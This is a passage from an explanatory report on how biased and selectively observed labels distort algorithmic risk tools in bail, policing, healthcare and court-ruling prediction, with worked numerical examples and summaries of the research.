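Consider two men with three arrests each over the past few years. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where 60% of offences lead to arrest, and the other lives somewhere with a rate of 30%. The first man has probably committed about five offences and the second about ten. Suppose that the average for men with records is six offences in both places, and that people tend to move halfway back towards the average in the next period. The forecasts are then:

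| | Past arrests | Past offences | Future offences | Future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed area | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Lightly policed area | 3 | 10 | 8 | 2.4 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives both men the same score. Adding neighbourhood improves its predictions of arrest, but makes the first man look more dangerous than the second when he is less dangerous.

The general result compares two models trained on the biased label. One uses a set of inputs $X$, and the other also uses an extra input $Z$. Let $\hat{Y}_{X,Z}$ be the second model's prediction and $Y$ the true outcome, such as offending. If "error" means the average squared difference between the prediction and $Y$, the theorem is equivalent to:

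$$\text{error with } Z - \text{error without } Z = E[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z} \mid X)] - 2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}, Y \mid X)]$$

The first term measures how much the extra input moves the scores of people who are otherwise alike, and it is never negative. The second term, the covariance, measures how much those movements follow true offending. If scores tend to rise as true offending falls, the covariance is negative and the extra input must increase the error. Even movements in the right direction can increase the error if they are too large.

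This leads to a practical rule for models in which the score rises or falls in a straight line with $Z$. The developer should leave $Z$ out if, among people with the same $X$, it goes with more of the recorded outcome but less of the true one, or the reverse. $Z$ should also be left out if it affects the predictions but has no relationship with the true outcome. The developer can check how $Z$ relates to the recorded outcome from the records, but needs knowledge or assumptions about unrecorded crime to judge how it relates to the true one.

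Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Their simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and a second model added whether the latest arrest was in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had really reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simple model predicted simulated offending better when they assumed that people from heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, while the model with location did better when they assumed that these people offended sufficiently more.

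This shows that the choice of inputs depends on an assumption about crime, but it can't show which assumption is right for that county. The team's other test, from healthcare, is more conclusive because the data included a measure of the true outcome. American health systems had used predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care, although Black patients often had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to treatment. The researchers compared a model that used 128 inputs about current health with one that added past costs and demographics, for a total of 150 inputs. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. Both results held for every programme size the researchers tried.

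More information generally helps if the label differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to the inputs, so none of this is an argument for using as few inputs as possible. Leaving out neighbourhood also does not fix the label, because past arrests still depend partly on where someone lives.

### More records of the wrong thing

Collecting more cases can fix a sample that is too small, but not a biased label. With 100 people from each group in the invented county, the estimated rates could easily be off from 18% and 12% by 6 or 7 points through chance. With 10,000 from each group, the estimates would be within a point of those figures, and the model would more reliably score A too high relative to B.

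Li and colleagues found that the problem can be even worse when developers choose new cases to make a model fairer. In one experiment, they trained models to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. They imagined an employer using income as a stand-in for what people deserve to earn, and created a "true" label by marking more women as deserving until the share was the same for women and men. They then added cases one at a time, using a method designed to improve accuracy and reduce the gap between groups.

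The model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against recorded incomes, and this gap shrank as the data grew. But measured against the simulated true label, the model was less accurate for women, and the gap widened. The method had therefore been directed at improving accuracy for men, when women were the group with less accurate predictions. A similar pattern appeared in a test on 1,471 Twitter posts, which were labeled as offensive or not and grouped by whether they were in African American English.

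Neither experiment used crime data. The researchers built the bias into the first, and for the second they chose the most biased human labeller available for each post. The experiments therefore don't show how often this happens, but a court could easily make the same mistake if it judged a data collection programme only by rearrests.

### Comparing the options

A developer who cannot observe offending has to pick the least bad substitute for it. The percentages below come from a federal sample that Skeem and Lowenkamp followed for nearly three years on average.

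| Label | What it measures | How common | How far enforcement shapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest | Police arrested the person for something, whether minor or serious | 27% | Heavily, especially for drug and driving offences |
| Violent arrest | Police arrested the person for an offence such as assault or robbery | 7% | Less by race, but a lot by place and type of crime |
| Conviction | The person was charged and found guilty | Usually rarer than arrest | By police, prosecutors and courts |
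| Missed court date | The person did not attend a hearing | Depends on the court | Little, once a case has begun |

Arrest for any offense is a popular outcome to predict partly because it is common, which makes it easier to predict from a small sample. A developer would need about 3,900 records to find as many violent arrests as there are arrests of any kind in 1,000 records. Accuracy figures can also mislead when the outcome is rare. A tool that predicted no violent arrests at all would be right for 93% of the people in the federal sample.

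Predicting conviction instead of arrest excludes many mistaken arrests, but it adds the effects of decisions by prosecutors and courts. Suppose that 70% of the recorded reoffenders in group A are convicted, compared with 50% in group B. The recorded rates become 12.6% and 6%, so A now looks more than twice as risky as B. If 50% are convicted in A and 75% in B instead, both groups have a recorded rate of 9%. The scores are then equal, but only because two distortions cancel out, and a new prosecutor could change that. Zilka and colleagues think racial disparities probably affect the step from arrest to conviction too.

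Some labels also include revocation, a return to custody for breaking the terms of release. Skeem and Lowenkamp call arrest or revocation potentially the most biased outcome they tested, because probation officers who know a person's risk score can also decide how closely to watch that person and what to report.

Missed court dates avoid much of this, but they are a bad label for deciding who is dangerous, because missing a hearing is little evidence of violence. The same label can also cover a person who flees the country and a person who misses a bus. It is a sensible label for deciding who needs a reminder or a lift to court.

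The tool should therefore predict the outcome that the court's decision is about. If a court wants to prevent serious violence, a score for any arrest is a poor guide, even if it predicts arrests accurately. Mayson argues that if no data fairly represent serious crime, there is no basis for predicting it, and that officials should not predict a different outcome just because it is easier to measure. Developers who still build a tool can at least score different outcomes separately, as the PSA does with its three scores. Fogliato and colleagues recommend tools that either account for differences in arrest rates or predict one particular type of crime, as some domestic violence tools already do.

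## Handling people whose outcome was never observed

A missed court date is a cleaner label than an arrest, but it is still a selective label. Guards bring detained defendants to court, and no later investigation can settle whether those defendants would have turned up if released.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used bail to explain this difficulty, which arises wherever a decision determines which outcomes are observed. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and Rotterdam learned whether welfare recipients had broken a rule only if it investigated them.

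Selective labels would do little harm if judges released people at random. In fact judges try to release those least likely to miss court, so released defendants are probably more reliable than detained ones, sometimes for reasons that never reach the file. The developer wants to know $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance that a person with recorded facts $X$ would miss court if released. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out, training on released people gives the answer to a different question:

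$$P(Y=1 \mid X, \text{ a judge chose to release this person})$$

Testing the tool has the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the test data come from the decisions the new system is supposed to improve.

### Five ways to treat a detained defendant

A developer must decide how to handle detained defendants in the data. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compared five options on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from January 2016 to June 2020. The models predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear, using facts such as age, criminal history, county and type of attorney.

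Steging and Zbiegień first had to decide whose outcomes to treat as unknown. The clearest cases were people whom a judge had refused bail. Only 0.01% of them missed court, usually because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. The researchers also treated the outcome as unknown when a judge had set bail and the defendant had not paid it in full, because these people usually stayed in jail and 99.3% of them appeared. They treated the outcome as known for people who had posted bail or had lost it by failing to appear.

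Some of this sorting is debatable. A defendant who cannot afford bail stays in jail even though the judge was willing to release him, and such people make up about a third of Americans in pretrial detention. The "unknown" cases also included those marked "bond terminated", on the grounds that these defendants usually appeared in court because they were detained. But about 6% of them missed court, so some were probably free.

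Observed outcomes can also depend on the conditions of release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who post bail have a financial reason to return to court. Their records therefore don't show how they would behave if a court released them without requiring money.

The five treatments each depend on an assumption about the people in jail:

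| Treatment | What the developer does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the record | Leaves the label as "appeared" | Detained people would have appeared if released |
| Detention as failure | Changes the label to "failed to appear" | Detained people would have missed court if released |
| Released only | Drops detained people from the training data | The cases with unknown outcomes are a random sample of all cases |
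| Released only, with weights | Drops detained people, and gives more influence to released people who resemble them | Everyone had some chance of release, and the data include everything that affected it |
| Nearest neighbours | Gives each detained person a label based on the 52 most similar released people | The measure of similarity captures what matters for appearing in court |

Nobody can verify these assumptions from the court's files, and the first two are almost certainly false if applied to every detained person. Leaving detained people out of the data does not avoid the problem. An earlier paper, *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025), distinguishes between leaving such cases out, which makes the sample unrepresentative, and keeping them in, which means training on outcomes that nobody can know.

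In the Pennsylvania study, Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model under each treatment: logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees. They compared the models' predictions for 18,147 cases they had set aside. Changing the treatment generally affected the predictions more than changing the type of model. The exception was weighting, which produced almost the same predictions as dropping detained people from the data.

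The treatment also affected which inputs the models relied on. In one of the tree-based models, nine inputs ranked among the fifteen most influential under every treatment, while another twelve did so under only one, two or three treatments. The main offence and the type of attorney were always in the top three.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have helped a developer choose a treatment, because the models' scores on people with known outcomes hardly differed. The scores were also poor, ranging from 9.8 to 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers wanted to illustrate the problem, not build the best possible tool, so a stronger model might be less sensitive to the treatment. They also trained the models on equal numbers of people who appeared and people who did not, although only about 3.8% of defendants in the data failed to appear. The models'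 outputs can therefore be used to compare treatments but not to estimate anyone's real risk.

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) found the same pattern with much more accurate models in a study of 2,676 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them, so nobody knows whether those patients would have recovered. The team tried ten ways of handling the missing outcomes, some of which used guesses from a panel of specialists.

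All ten models did about equally well on patients with known outcomes. Given one patient who had recovered and one who had not, each model ranked them correctly between 92.1% and 92.7% of the time. But the models' predictions varied widely for the 1,650 patients whose outcomes were unknown. Clinicians often use a 1% chance of recovery as a threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment. Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 52% of these patients fell at or below it. For 323 of them, about a fifth, one model put the chance of recovery at no more than 1% while another put it above 10%.

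Again, weighting did very little. It changed the share at or below the threshold from 30.1% to 31.0%.

### Why weighting changes so little

Weighting sounds as if it ought to work. If a court releases 80% of first-time defendants and 20% of people with long records, the released group contains too few people with long records. The developer can correct the mix by giving each released person $i$ the weight

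$$w_i = \frac{1}{P(\text{released} \mid X_i)}$$

A released first-time defendant then counts 1.25 times, and a released defendant with a long record counts five times. The weighted data have the same mix of criminal records as the full set of defendants.

But a model that uses criminal record as an input already scores people with long records separately. It bases their score on the released people with long records, and counting each of those people five times doesn't change their average outcome. Weighting matters mainly when the model is too simple to fit each kind of person separately. This is a likely reason for the small effects in Pennsylvania and in the medical study, which both used fairly flexible models.

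Weighting also cannot correct for facts that are missing from the data. For example, a judge may have released only the few people with long records whose employers vouched for them. If the data do not mention employers, the developer will give extra influence to people who were unusually likely to return to court.

Some defendants have no chance of release. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. For these defendants, the weighting formula would require dividing by zero, and there is no released person to give the weight to. Any score for them is an extrapolation from people charged with other offenses.

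The 2018 paper proposes using the officials' own judgement to fill this gap. Every case has a decision, so the developer can train a model to predict it. Judges nearly always detain people whose predicted chance of release is below 5%. The developer adds these cases to the training data with the outcome the judges apparently expected, and uses weights for the rest.

The team tested the idea on 83,311 referrals to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate, and the model predicted whether authorities would remove the child from home within two years. In the real data, the method made no visible difference to overall performance, because few calls were of a type that workers almost always dismissed.

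The researchers then altered the data so that workers had confidently dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated calls scored the dismissed ones inaccurately, and tests on investigated calls did not reveal this. Adding the workers' decisions fixed the problem. The experiment shows that a standard test can miss a serious failure, but it cannot show that real call workers are right when they agree, because the researchers built that assumption into the data.

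Usually only one official decides each case, so apparent agreement may be the habit of a single person who handles all cases of that kind. To address this, a later version of the method, described in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), checks how much a predicted decision would change if each official's past cases had slightly more influence. If the prediction doesn't depend mainly on a small group of officials, the agreement is more likely to be general.

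Officials may still agree because they share a prejudice, and the 2021 paper warns that the data alone cannot rule this out. There may be good reason to trust specialists when they all agree about child abuse calls or cardiac arrest, but that trust is harder to justify for bail. If every judge in a county detains people from one neighbourhood, the method records them all as people who would have missed court.

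### When harsher treatment lowers a group's scores

Steging and Zbiegień left the effect on fairness between groups for future work. Six years earlier, Rambachan and Roth (2020) had answered part of this question mathematically in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*. They asked how a group's scores change as officials discriminate against it more. The slogan implies that the algorithm will become harsher towards the group, which they call bias inheritance. They proved that under certain conditions it becomes more lenient instead, which they call bias reversal.

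The main example is police searches. An officer stops a pedestrian and decides whether to search for contraband, such as drugs or a weapon. Let $Y$ be 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 otherwise. Let $X$ be the facts the officer records, such as the person's age and the time and place of the stop. Let $U$ be what the officer notices but does not record, such as nervous behaviour. Let $R$ be 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones.

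The officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost $c$ for each search. A biased officer also gains an extra amount $\tau$ from searching a Black person, whatever the search turns up. The officer therefore searches if

$$E[Y \mid X, U, R] \ge c - \tau R$$

The left side is the officer's estimate of the chance of finding contraband, which the model assumes is correct. The right side is the threshold, which is $c$ for white pedestrians and $c - \tau$, a lower value, for Black pedestrians, so a larger $\tau$ means more discrimination. The extra gain $\tau$ could come from conscious hostility, less downside for officers in searching Black people, or a mistaken belief.

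Suppose some Black pedestrians look identical in the records, but officers can tell that a third of them have a 10% chance of carrying contraband, a third have a 30% chance and a third have a 50% chance. If officers search only people whose chance is above 40%, they search the riskiest third and find contraband in 50% of searches. If bias lowers that threshold to 20%, they also search the middle third, and the share of searches that find contraband falls to 40%. If officers are so biased that they search everyone, it falls to 30%, the average for the whole group.

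A model trained on the searches will predict 50%, 40% or 30% for everyone in the group. The more the officers discriminate, the less dangerous the group looks. The first theorem says that this holds generally:

**Theorem 1.** For any recorded facts $x$, the predicted risk for Black pedestrians, $E[Y \mid X=x, R=1, \text{searched}]$, stays the same or falls as $\tau$ rises. The predicted risk for white pedestrians does not change.

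The proof is short. Let $\mu_{x,r}$ be the average risk among people of race $r$ with recorded facts $x$. Let $U^*$ be the difference between the officer's estimate for a particular person and this average. The officer searches when $\mu_{x,r} + U^*$ reaches the threshold, which is the same as

$$U^* \ge T, \quad \text{where } T = c - \tau r - \mu_{x,r}$$

The average risk among people searched is therefore

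$$E[Y \mid x, r, \text{searched}] = \mu_{x,r} + E[U^* \mid x, r, \, U^* \ge T]$$

For Black pedestrians, raising $\tau$ lowers $T$. The people this adds to the searched group have a smaller $U^*$ than anyone already in it, so the group's average $U^*$ cannot go up. For white pedestrians, $r$ is 0, so $\tau$ drops out of the formula and has no effect.

The result depends on training the model to predict contraband among people whom officers searched. A developer could instead include everyone whom officers stopped and use the decision to search as the label. Another option is to label a person 1 if officers searched them and found something, and 0 otherwise, which assumes that people whom officers did not search were carrying nothing. Both choices produce bias inheritance:

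**Theorem 2.** The predicted chance that officers search a Black pedestrian, $E[\text{searched} \mid X=x, R=1]$, stays the same or rises as $\tau$ rises.

**Theorem 3.** The predicted chance that officers search a Black pedestrian and find contraband, $E[Y \times \text{searched} \mid X=x, R=1]$, also stays the same or rises.

These two results hold because a lower threshold can only add searches, and every extra search can only add to the number of finds. The three choices compare as follows, using the invented pedestrians:

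| Label | People in the training data | Score with no bias | Score with some bias | Score if officers search everyone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband found | Only people searched | 50% | 40% | 30% | Bias reversal |
| Officer searched | Everyone stopped | 33% | 67% | 100% | Bias inheritance |
| Officer searched and found contraband | Everyone stopped | 17% | 27% | 30% | Bias inheritance |

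Rambachan and Roth's point about Theorem 1 is that if a tool trained on biased searches is unfair to Black people, a tool trained on unbiased searches would be at least as unfair by any sensible standard. The second tool would give Black people higher scores and leave white people's unchanged. Removing the bias in the old searches would therefore not help Black people if the developer still ignored how officers had chosen whom to search. Rambachan and Roth do not claim that any of these scores is fair.

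### The stop-and-frisk simulation

The theorems describe a perfect model with unlimited data. To test whether the effects would appear in realistic data, Rambachan and Roth used records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped people on the street and searched some of them. The records cover 2008 to 2013 and include more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches.

The researchers kept only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people that had led to a search, so they knew whether each person had been carrying contraband. They split these records in two and used the first part to train a stand-in for the officer's judgement, a model that predicted contraband from race, the recorded facts and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object.

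In the second part, they used its predictions to "undo" some of the searches. They treated people whose predicted risk was below a threshold as if they had never been searched. They always kept half of the searches, but varied the thresholds for Black and white people so that Black people made up 80% to 95% of those kept. This created a series of datasets with different amounts of discrimination.

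They then trained new models on each dataset, leaving out the officer's stated reason to simulate unrecorded information. For each model, they measured the share of Black people in the riskier half of the predictions. As discrimination increased, this share fell when the model predicted contraband among the people searched, but rose when it predicted either the search itself or a search that found contraband.

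All three results match the theorems. The simulation suggests that the effects are large enough to show up in ordinary models trained on real people's characteristics. It provides much less evidence about the New York police, because the researchers removed searches according to their own threshold rule, and real officers may discriminate in other ways.

### The same reasoning applied to bail

Discrimination in police searches produces more records about the group that suffers it, whereas discrimination in bail produces fewer, because the judge detains people whose behaviour would otherwise have become known. Rambachan and Roth use hiring to show that reversal can also occur when discrimination reduces the number of records. If a manager hires Black applicants only when they are exceptional in ways that do not appear on the application form, the few who are hired will perform very well. A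 model trained on employees will then predict high performance for Black applicants in general.

Their paper does not work through a bail case, but the model carries over easily. Let $Y$ now be 1 if the person would miss court. The judge releases someone if

$$E[Y \mid X, U, R] \le c - \tau R$$

so a biased judge demands a lower risk from the group with $R = 1$.

Suppose 300 defendants from this group have files that look the same, but unrecorded facts divide them into three types of 100 people each, with risks of 10%, 30% and 50%. A fair judge who releases anyone with a risk of up to 40% lets the first two types go. A biased judge who sets the limit at 20% for this group releases only the first type.

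Under the fair judge, 40 of the 200 released people miss court, and a model trained on them predicts 20%. Under the biased judge, 10 of the 100 released people miss court and the model predicts 10%. The true average is 30% in both cases. The other treatments of the detained give very different answers:

| What the developer does with detained people | Score under the fair judge | Score under the biased judge | Result |
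|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 20% | 10% | Bias reversal |
| Counts them as having missed court | 47% | 70% | Bias inheritance |
| Counts them as having appeared | 13% | 3% | Bias reversal |

The second row adds the 100 or 200 detained people to those who missed court, and the third adds them to those who appeared. The same defendants and the same prejudiced judge can therefore produce a score of 3% or 70%, depending on a decision a developer might make while cleaning the data.

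Filling in the missing outcomes does not always make the algorithm inherit the bias. In the search example, the missing outcomes belong to people the police left alone, and labelling them harmless makes the people they searched look worse. In bail, the missing outcomes belong to the people the judge treated most harshly. Labelling these people as failures repeats the judge's view, while labelling them as successes makes a group look safer the more of its members the judge locks up.

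Testing the model on a set-aside sample of the released people would not reveal the error in the first row. Under the biased judge, 10% of them would miss court, as the model predicted. But if the court relied on the score and released everyone in the group, there would be 90 missed hearings instead of the expected 30.

Bias reversal is therefore not the same as correcting the judge's bias. Rambachan and Roth distinguish between a prediction that favours a group and one that is accurate. More discrimination moves the score towards the true 30% in the search example, but in the bail example it moves the score further from the true rate, from 10 points too low to 20 points too low. People in the group are more likely to be released, but the court badly underestimates how many of them need a reminder or a lift to the hearing.

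Conversely, past leniency can make a tool harsher. If a judge is especially lenient to the group and releases all 300, the model will predict 30%, higher than the 20% under the fair judge.

### Where the result stops

The most important limit is that Rambachan and Roth assume that the label itself is accurate. This is fairly plausible for missed court dates and much less so for arrests. Suppose the tool predicts a new arrest instead, and the three types have a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of committing an offence. One group of defendants faces the fair judge, and police record 40% of the offences that its released members commit. A second group with the same risks faces the biased judge, and police record 90% of its offences. The scores are then:

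$$20\% \times 0.4 = 8\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10\% \times 0.9 = 9\%$$

The second group gets the slightly higher score because the bias in policing outweighs the reversal from the judge's bias. With other numbers, the reversal could be larger, and the second group would score lower. A developer who knows only that both judges and police have discriminated cannot tell which way the scores will be wrong.

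The effect also depends on the kind of discrimination. The biased judge in the model ranks people within the group correctly but sets a stricter limit for them. Another judge might be unable to tell the group's members apart, perhaps because he pays less attention to their circumstances or doesn't understand their language. If he detains 200 of the 300 at random, the released people are a fair sample of the group, and an algorithm trained on them predicts 30%. That is three times the group's score under the biased judge, although both judges detain the same number of its members. It is also higher than the 20% under the fair judge, so this kind of discrimination leads to bias inheritance even with accurate labels.

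Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are less accurate for one group than another, may lead to different conclusions. But they show that reversal can still occur when officials' assessments contain some random error. The error must be unrelated to the person's unrecorded characteristics and true outcome, and its distribution must meet a technical condition.

The officials must also know something that isn't in the data. If judges relied only on recorded facts, the people they released would be representative of everyone with the same file. Discrimination would then not change the predictions for any type of file with some released people, though it could remove other types from the training data completely.

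The theorems also assume that race is one of the model's inputs, but many legal tools leave it out. This makes little difference if the other inputs reveal race almost perfectly. Otherwise, when prejudice against one group changes the predicted risk, the change can also apply to people outside that group. Suppose the only input is whether someone was stopped in the north or the south of a city, and nearly everyone in the north is white. If prejudiced officers start searching more of the few Black people in the north and find little, the predicted risk falls for everyone there, and most of those who benefit are white.

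Finally, the comparison holds people's recorded facts fixed, but discrimination may change those facts too. Heavy policing can add to someone's prior arrests, which may raise his score even if reversal lowers the score for any given number of arrests. Mayson's argument about unequal records is mostly about problems of this kind, so the theorems do not refute it. They do refute the general claim that more prejudice in past decisions always makes an algorithm harsher.

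### What a developer should report

The true risk in a group is an average of two rates, one known and one unknown. If $s$ is the share of people whom judges released,

$$\text{true risk} = s \times \text{rate among released} + (1-s) \times \text{rate if the detained had been released}$$

The unknown failure rate among the detained must lie between 0% and 100%. Counting them all as having appeared gives the lowest possible value for the whole group's true risk, and counting them all as failures gives the highest. In the bail example, the range is 13% to 47% under the fair judge and 3% to 70% under the biased one. Both ranges contain the true rate of 30%. The width of the range always equals the share of people detained, so records from a harsher judge leave more uncertainty about the true risk.

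Steging and Zbiegień suggest using the two extreme treatments as limits in a sensitivity test. These limits are strict for a group's average but only a rough guide to an individual's score, because a simple model may not fit every kind of person well.

Narrowing the ranges requires a further assumption. If the developer assumes that detained people are at least as likely to miss court as released people with the same file, the lower limit rises to the rate among the released, and the ranges become 20% to 47% and 10% to 70%. This assumption may be reasonable where judges detain people because they seem risky, but it is less convincing for people who stayed in jail because they could not afford bail.

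*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the same trade-off in evaluating algorithms. When the judge knows things that are not in the data, the paper offers only a partial answer, for certain measures of performance. It gives a single answer only by assuming that the recorded facts account for the missing outcomes and that every type of person had a real chance of being in the data. Economists have found another source of information in New York City, where cases reach bail judges more or less at random, so lenient judges' decisions provide some evidence about people whom stricter judges would have detained.

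Experts' opinions can also stand in for the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting patients' recovery, measures accuracy in the usual way where the outcome is known and compares the model's predictions with specialists' guesses where it is not. A court could ask a panel of judges how likely each detained person was to return to court if released. But if the panel shared the prejudices of the judge who ordered the detention, a tool that repeated those prejudices would score well.

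Missing outcomes can distort tests of fairness as well as tests of accuracy. The share of each group that a tool marks as high risk is easy to calculate for everybody, but the false positive rate depends on what people went on to do. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats measuring gaps between groups only among accepted people as the naive approach. The paper also considers predicting the missing outcomes, but in bail that would again require choosing how to handle them. Liu and colleagues cite lending studies in which tests on approved applicants were misleading about both accuracy and fairness among all applicants. Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou argued in 2018 that a correction for unfairness can leave some of it in place if the correction relies on the same selective labels.

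At a minimum, the developer of a bail tool should state how many people in the records had no usable outcome, how the developer treated them and why. The statement should cover people who could not pay bail separately from people whom a judge refused to release, because different assumptions are plausible for each group. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend also listing the assumptions behind the chosen method, whether anyone has verified them, and any arbitrary choices, such as how many similar people (nearest neighbours) to copy outcomes from.

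The developer should then retrain the tool under the other treatments and publish how the scores change, especially for the people without known outcomes. The most useful figures for a court would be how many defendants move between low and high risk, and whether more of them come from one group. If 2% of defendants change category, the missing outcomes may not matter much, but if 40% do, the tool's ratings in those cases depend mostly on what the developer assumed about people in jail.

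Defendants need this information too. Steging and Zbiegień point out that a defendant can dispute a false record of a missed hearing but cannot prove what he would have done if a judge had released him. He also cannot prove what the detained people in the training data would have done, even though their assumed failures raise his score. His lawyer can at least ask what his score would be if the unobserved outcomes were handled differently, provided the developer has calculated it.

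Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest predicting something that has no missing outcomes, such as how experts assessed similar cases in the past. A court could do this easily because it has a record of every bail decision. But the label would then be the judge's decision, so the model would inherit whatever bias the judges had, as in Theorem 2. Such a tool would have to present its output as a description of how judges usually rule, not as an estimate of the defendant's risk.

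## Training on court decisions and legal texts

Classifiers that predict court rulings, such as whether a claimant will win, learn from judges' past decisions, so they inherit any prejudice in those decisions, as in Rambachan and Roth's second theorem. People also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to suggest rulings or sentences.

A bail tool's predictions can at least be checked against whether defendants came to court. There is no similar check for a classifier trained on judgments because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, the legal correctness of an opinion is very hard to measure. Developers usually test these classifiers on how well they match other judges' decisions, so one that accurately reproduces a prejudiced court's decisions scores well.

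Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, trained models to copy judges' decisions in drug and theft cases from Cook County, Illinois, and treated the result as a "typical" judge. In the records, 62% of Black men and 64% of white men were released without paying bail, compared with 49% of Black women and 53% of white women. A model that copied these judges accurately would reproduce the gaps. The raw figures don't show how much of each gap comes from prejudice, since the groups' cases may have differed.

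### Which disputes end in a judgment

A dispute leads to a judgment only if the parties don't settle or drop it first. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), Priest and Klein argued that the disputes that reach trial are therefore unrepresentative of disputes in general. Klerman and Lee's 2025 review, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explains the model behind this argument and how well it has held up.

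In the model, each dispute is a point on a line. In a negligence claim, for example, the less care the defendant took, the further right the point is. The plaintiff wins if the point is at or to the right of the legal standard. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the dispute's position with some error.

Let $P_p$ be the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning, and $P_d$ the defendant's estimate of that same chance. Let $J$ be the damages at stake, $C$ the two sides' combined cost of a trial and $S$ their combined cost of settling. They go to trial if

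$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C-S}{J}$$

The left side is the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning minus the defendant's estimate of it. The right side is what they would save by settling, as a share of the damages. If the damages are $30,000 and a trial costs $6,000 more than a settlement, they settle unless her estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

Close cases are more likely to reach trial. Suppose the plaintiff thinks her case is right at the legal standard, so she puts her chance of winning at 50%. The defendant's estimate of the facts is one standard deviation less favourable to her, so he puts it at 16%. They differ by 34 percentage points and go to trial. If both estimates of the facts were two standard deviations lower, the two sides would disagree just as much about the facts, but they would put her chance at about 2% and 0.1%. They would settle,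 because both would know that she was very likely to lose.

In the invented county, suppose tenants bring 1,000 claims about deposits and 1,000 about repairs. Half of the close claims go to trial, but only 5% of the strong and weak ones do:

| | Strong claims (90% chance of winning) | Close claims (50%) | Weak claims (10%) | Win rate if all went to trial | Win rate in judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
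| Deposits | 600, with 30 tried | 200, with 100 tried | 200, with 10 tried | 66% | 56% |
| Repairs | 200, with 10 tried | 200, with 100 tried | 600, with 30 tried | 34% | 44% |

A classifier given only the type of claim would learn the figures in the last column. It would underestimate the chances of success for deposit claims and overestimate them for repair claims.

Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs' win rate at trial would approach 50% as both sides became better at forecasting the result, provided they had the same amount at stake. Most studies find win rates other than 50%, perhaps partly because real forecasts are not accurate enough. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds, well below the 99% that Priest and Klein assumed, and in other countries it is often 20% or lower.

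The more basic claim, that trials are not a random sample, has much better support. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review medical malpractice files, including files from settled claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. At these rates, if half of all claims involved an error, only 30% of the claims at trial would.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Klerman studied thirteenth-century private prosecutions from a period when judges had begun asking juries for verdicts even in settled cases. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in unsettled cases and 37% in settled ones. A study of New York City injury claims found little or no selection by value. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for settlement without knowing how settlement works in the court that produced the data.

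Selection can also exaggerate a judge's prejudice. Suppose the county's judge is fair in strong and weak deposit claims, but lowers group B's chance of winning a close one from 50% to 40%. If every claim went to trial, B's win rate would fall by 2 points, from 66% to 64%. In the judgments it falls by 7 points, from 56% to 49%, because most trials involve close claims. A classifier that cannot tell close claims from strong ones would apply this larger penalty to everyone in B.

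That example assumes that the parties settle as if the judge were fair. If their lawyers know that he demands more proof from group B, B's tenants may settle or drop claims that would have been close for anyone else. The claims they take to trial will be close by the stricter standard, so B may win about as often as A. Equal win rates are therefore weak evidence of equal treatment. Priest and Klein thought this selection was so strong that nothing could be inferred about the legal standard from win rates, but Klerman and Lee show that some inference is possible. A classifier that uses the facts of each case can learn the stricter standard even if win rates are equal, because B's tenants need better evidence to have the same chance of winning.

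### Which judgments reach the data

Many judgments never reach the databases that developers use. American federal appeal courts call nearly 90% of their decisions "unpublished", which officially means only that they do not set a precedent. Lawyers often assume that they can still look these decisions up. In *Invisible Adjudication in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Kagan, Gill and Marouf (2018) searched the two main commercial databases for the decisions in 1,646 immigration cases sampled from the courts' own filing system. Westlaw had almost none of the unpublished ones. Lexis had more, but lacked nearly half of the decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the largest of these courts.

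*Missing Decisions* (2021) reports a similar problem across federal appeals, though immigration may be an extreme case. In most circuits, at least a quarter of the decisions that courts reported making on the merits never reached Westlaw or Lexis.

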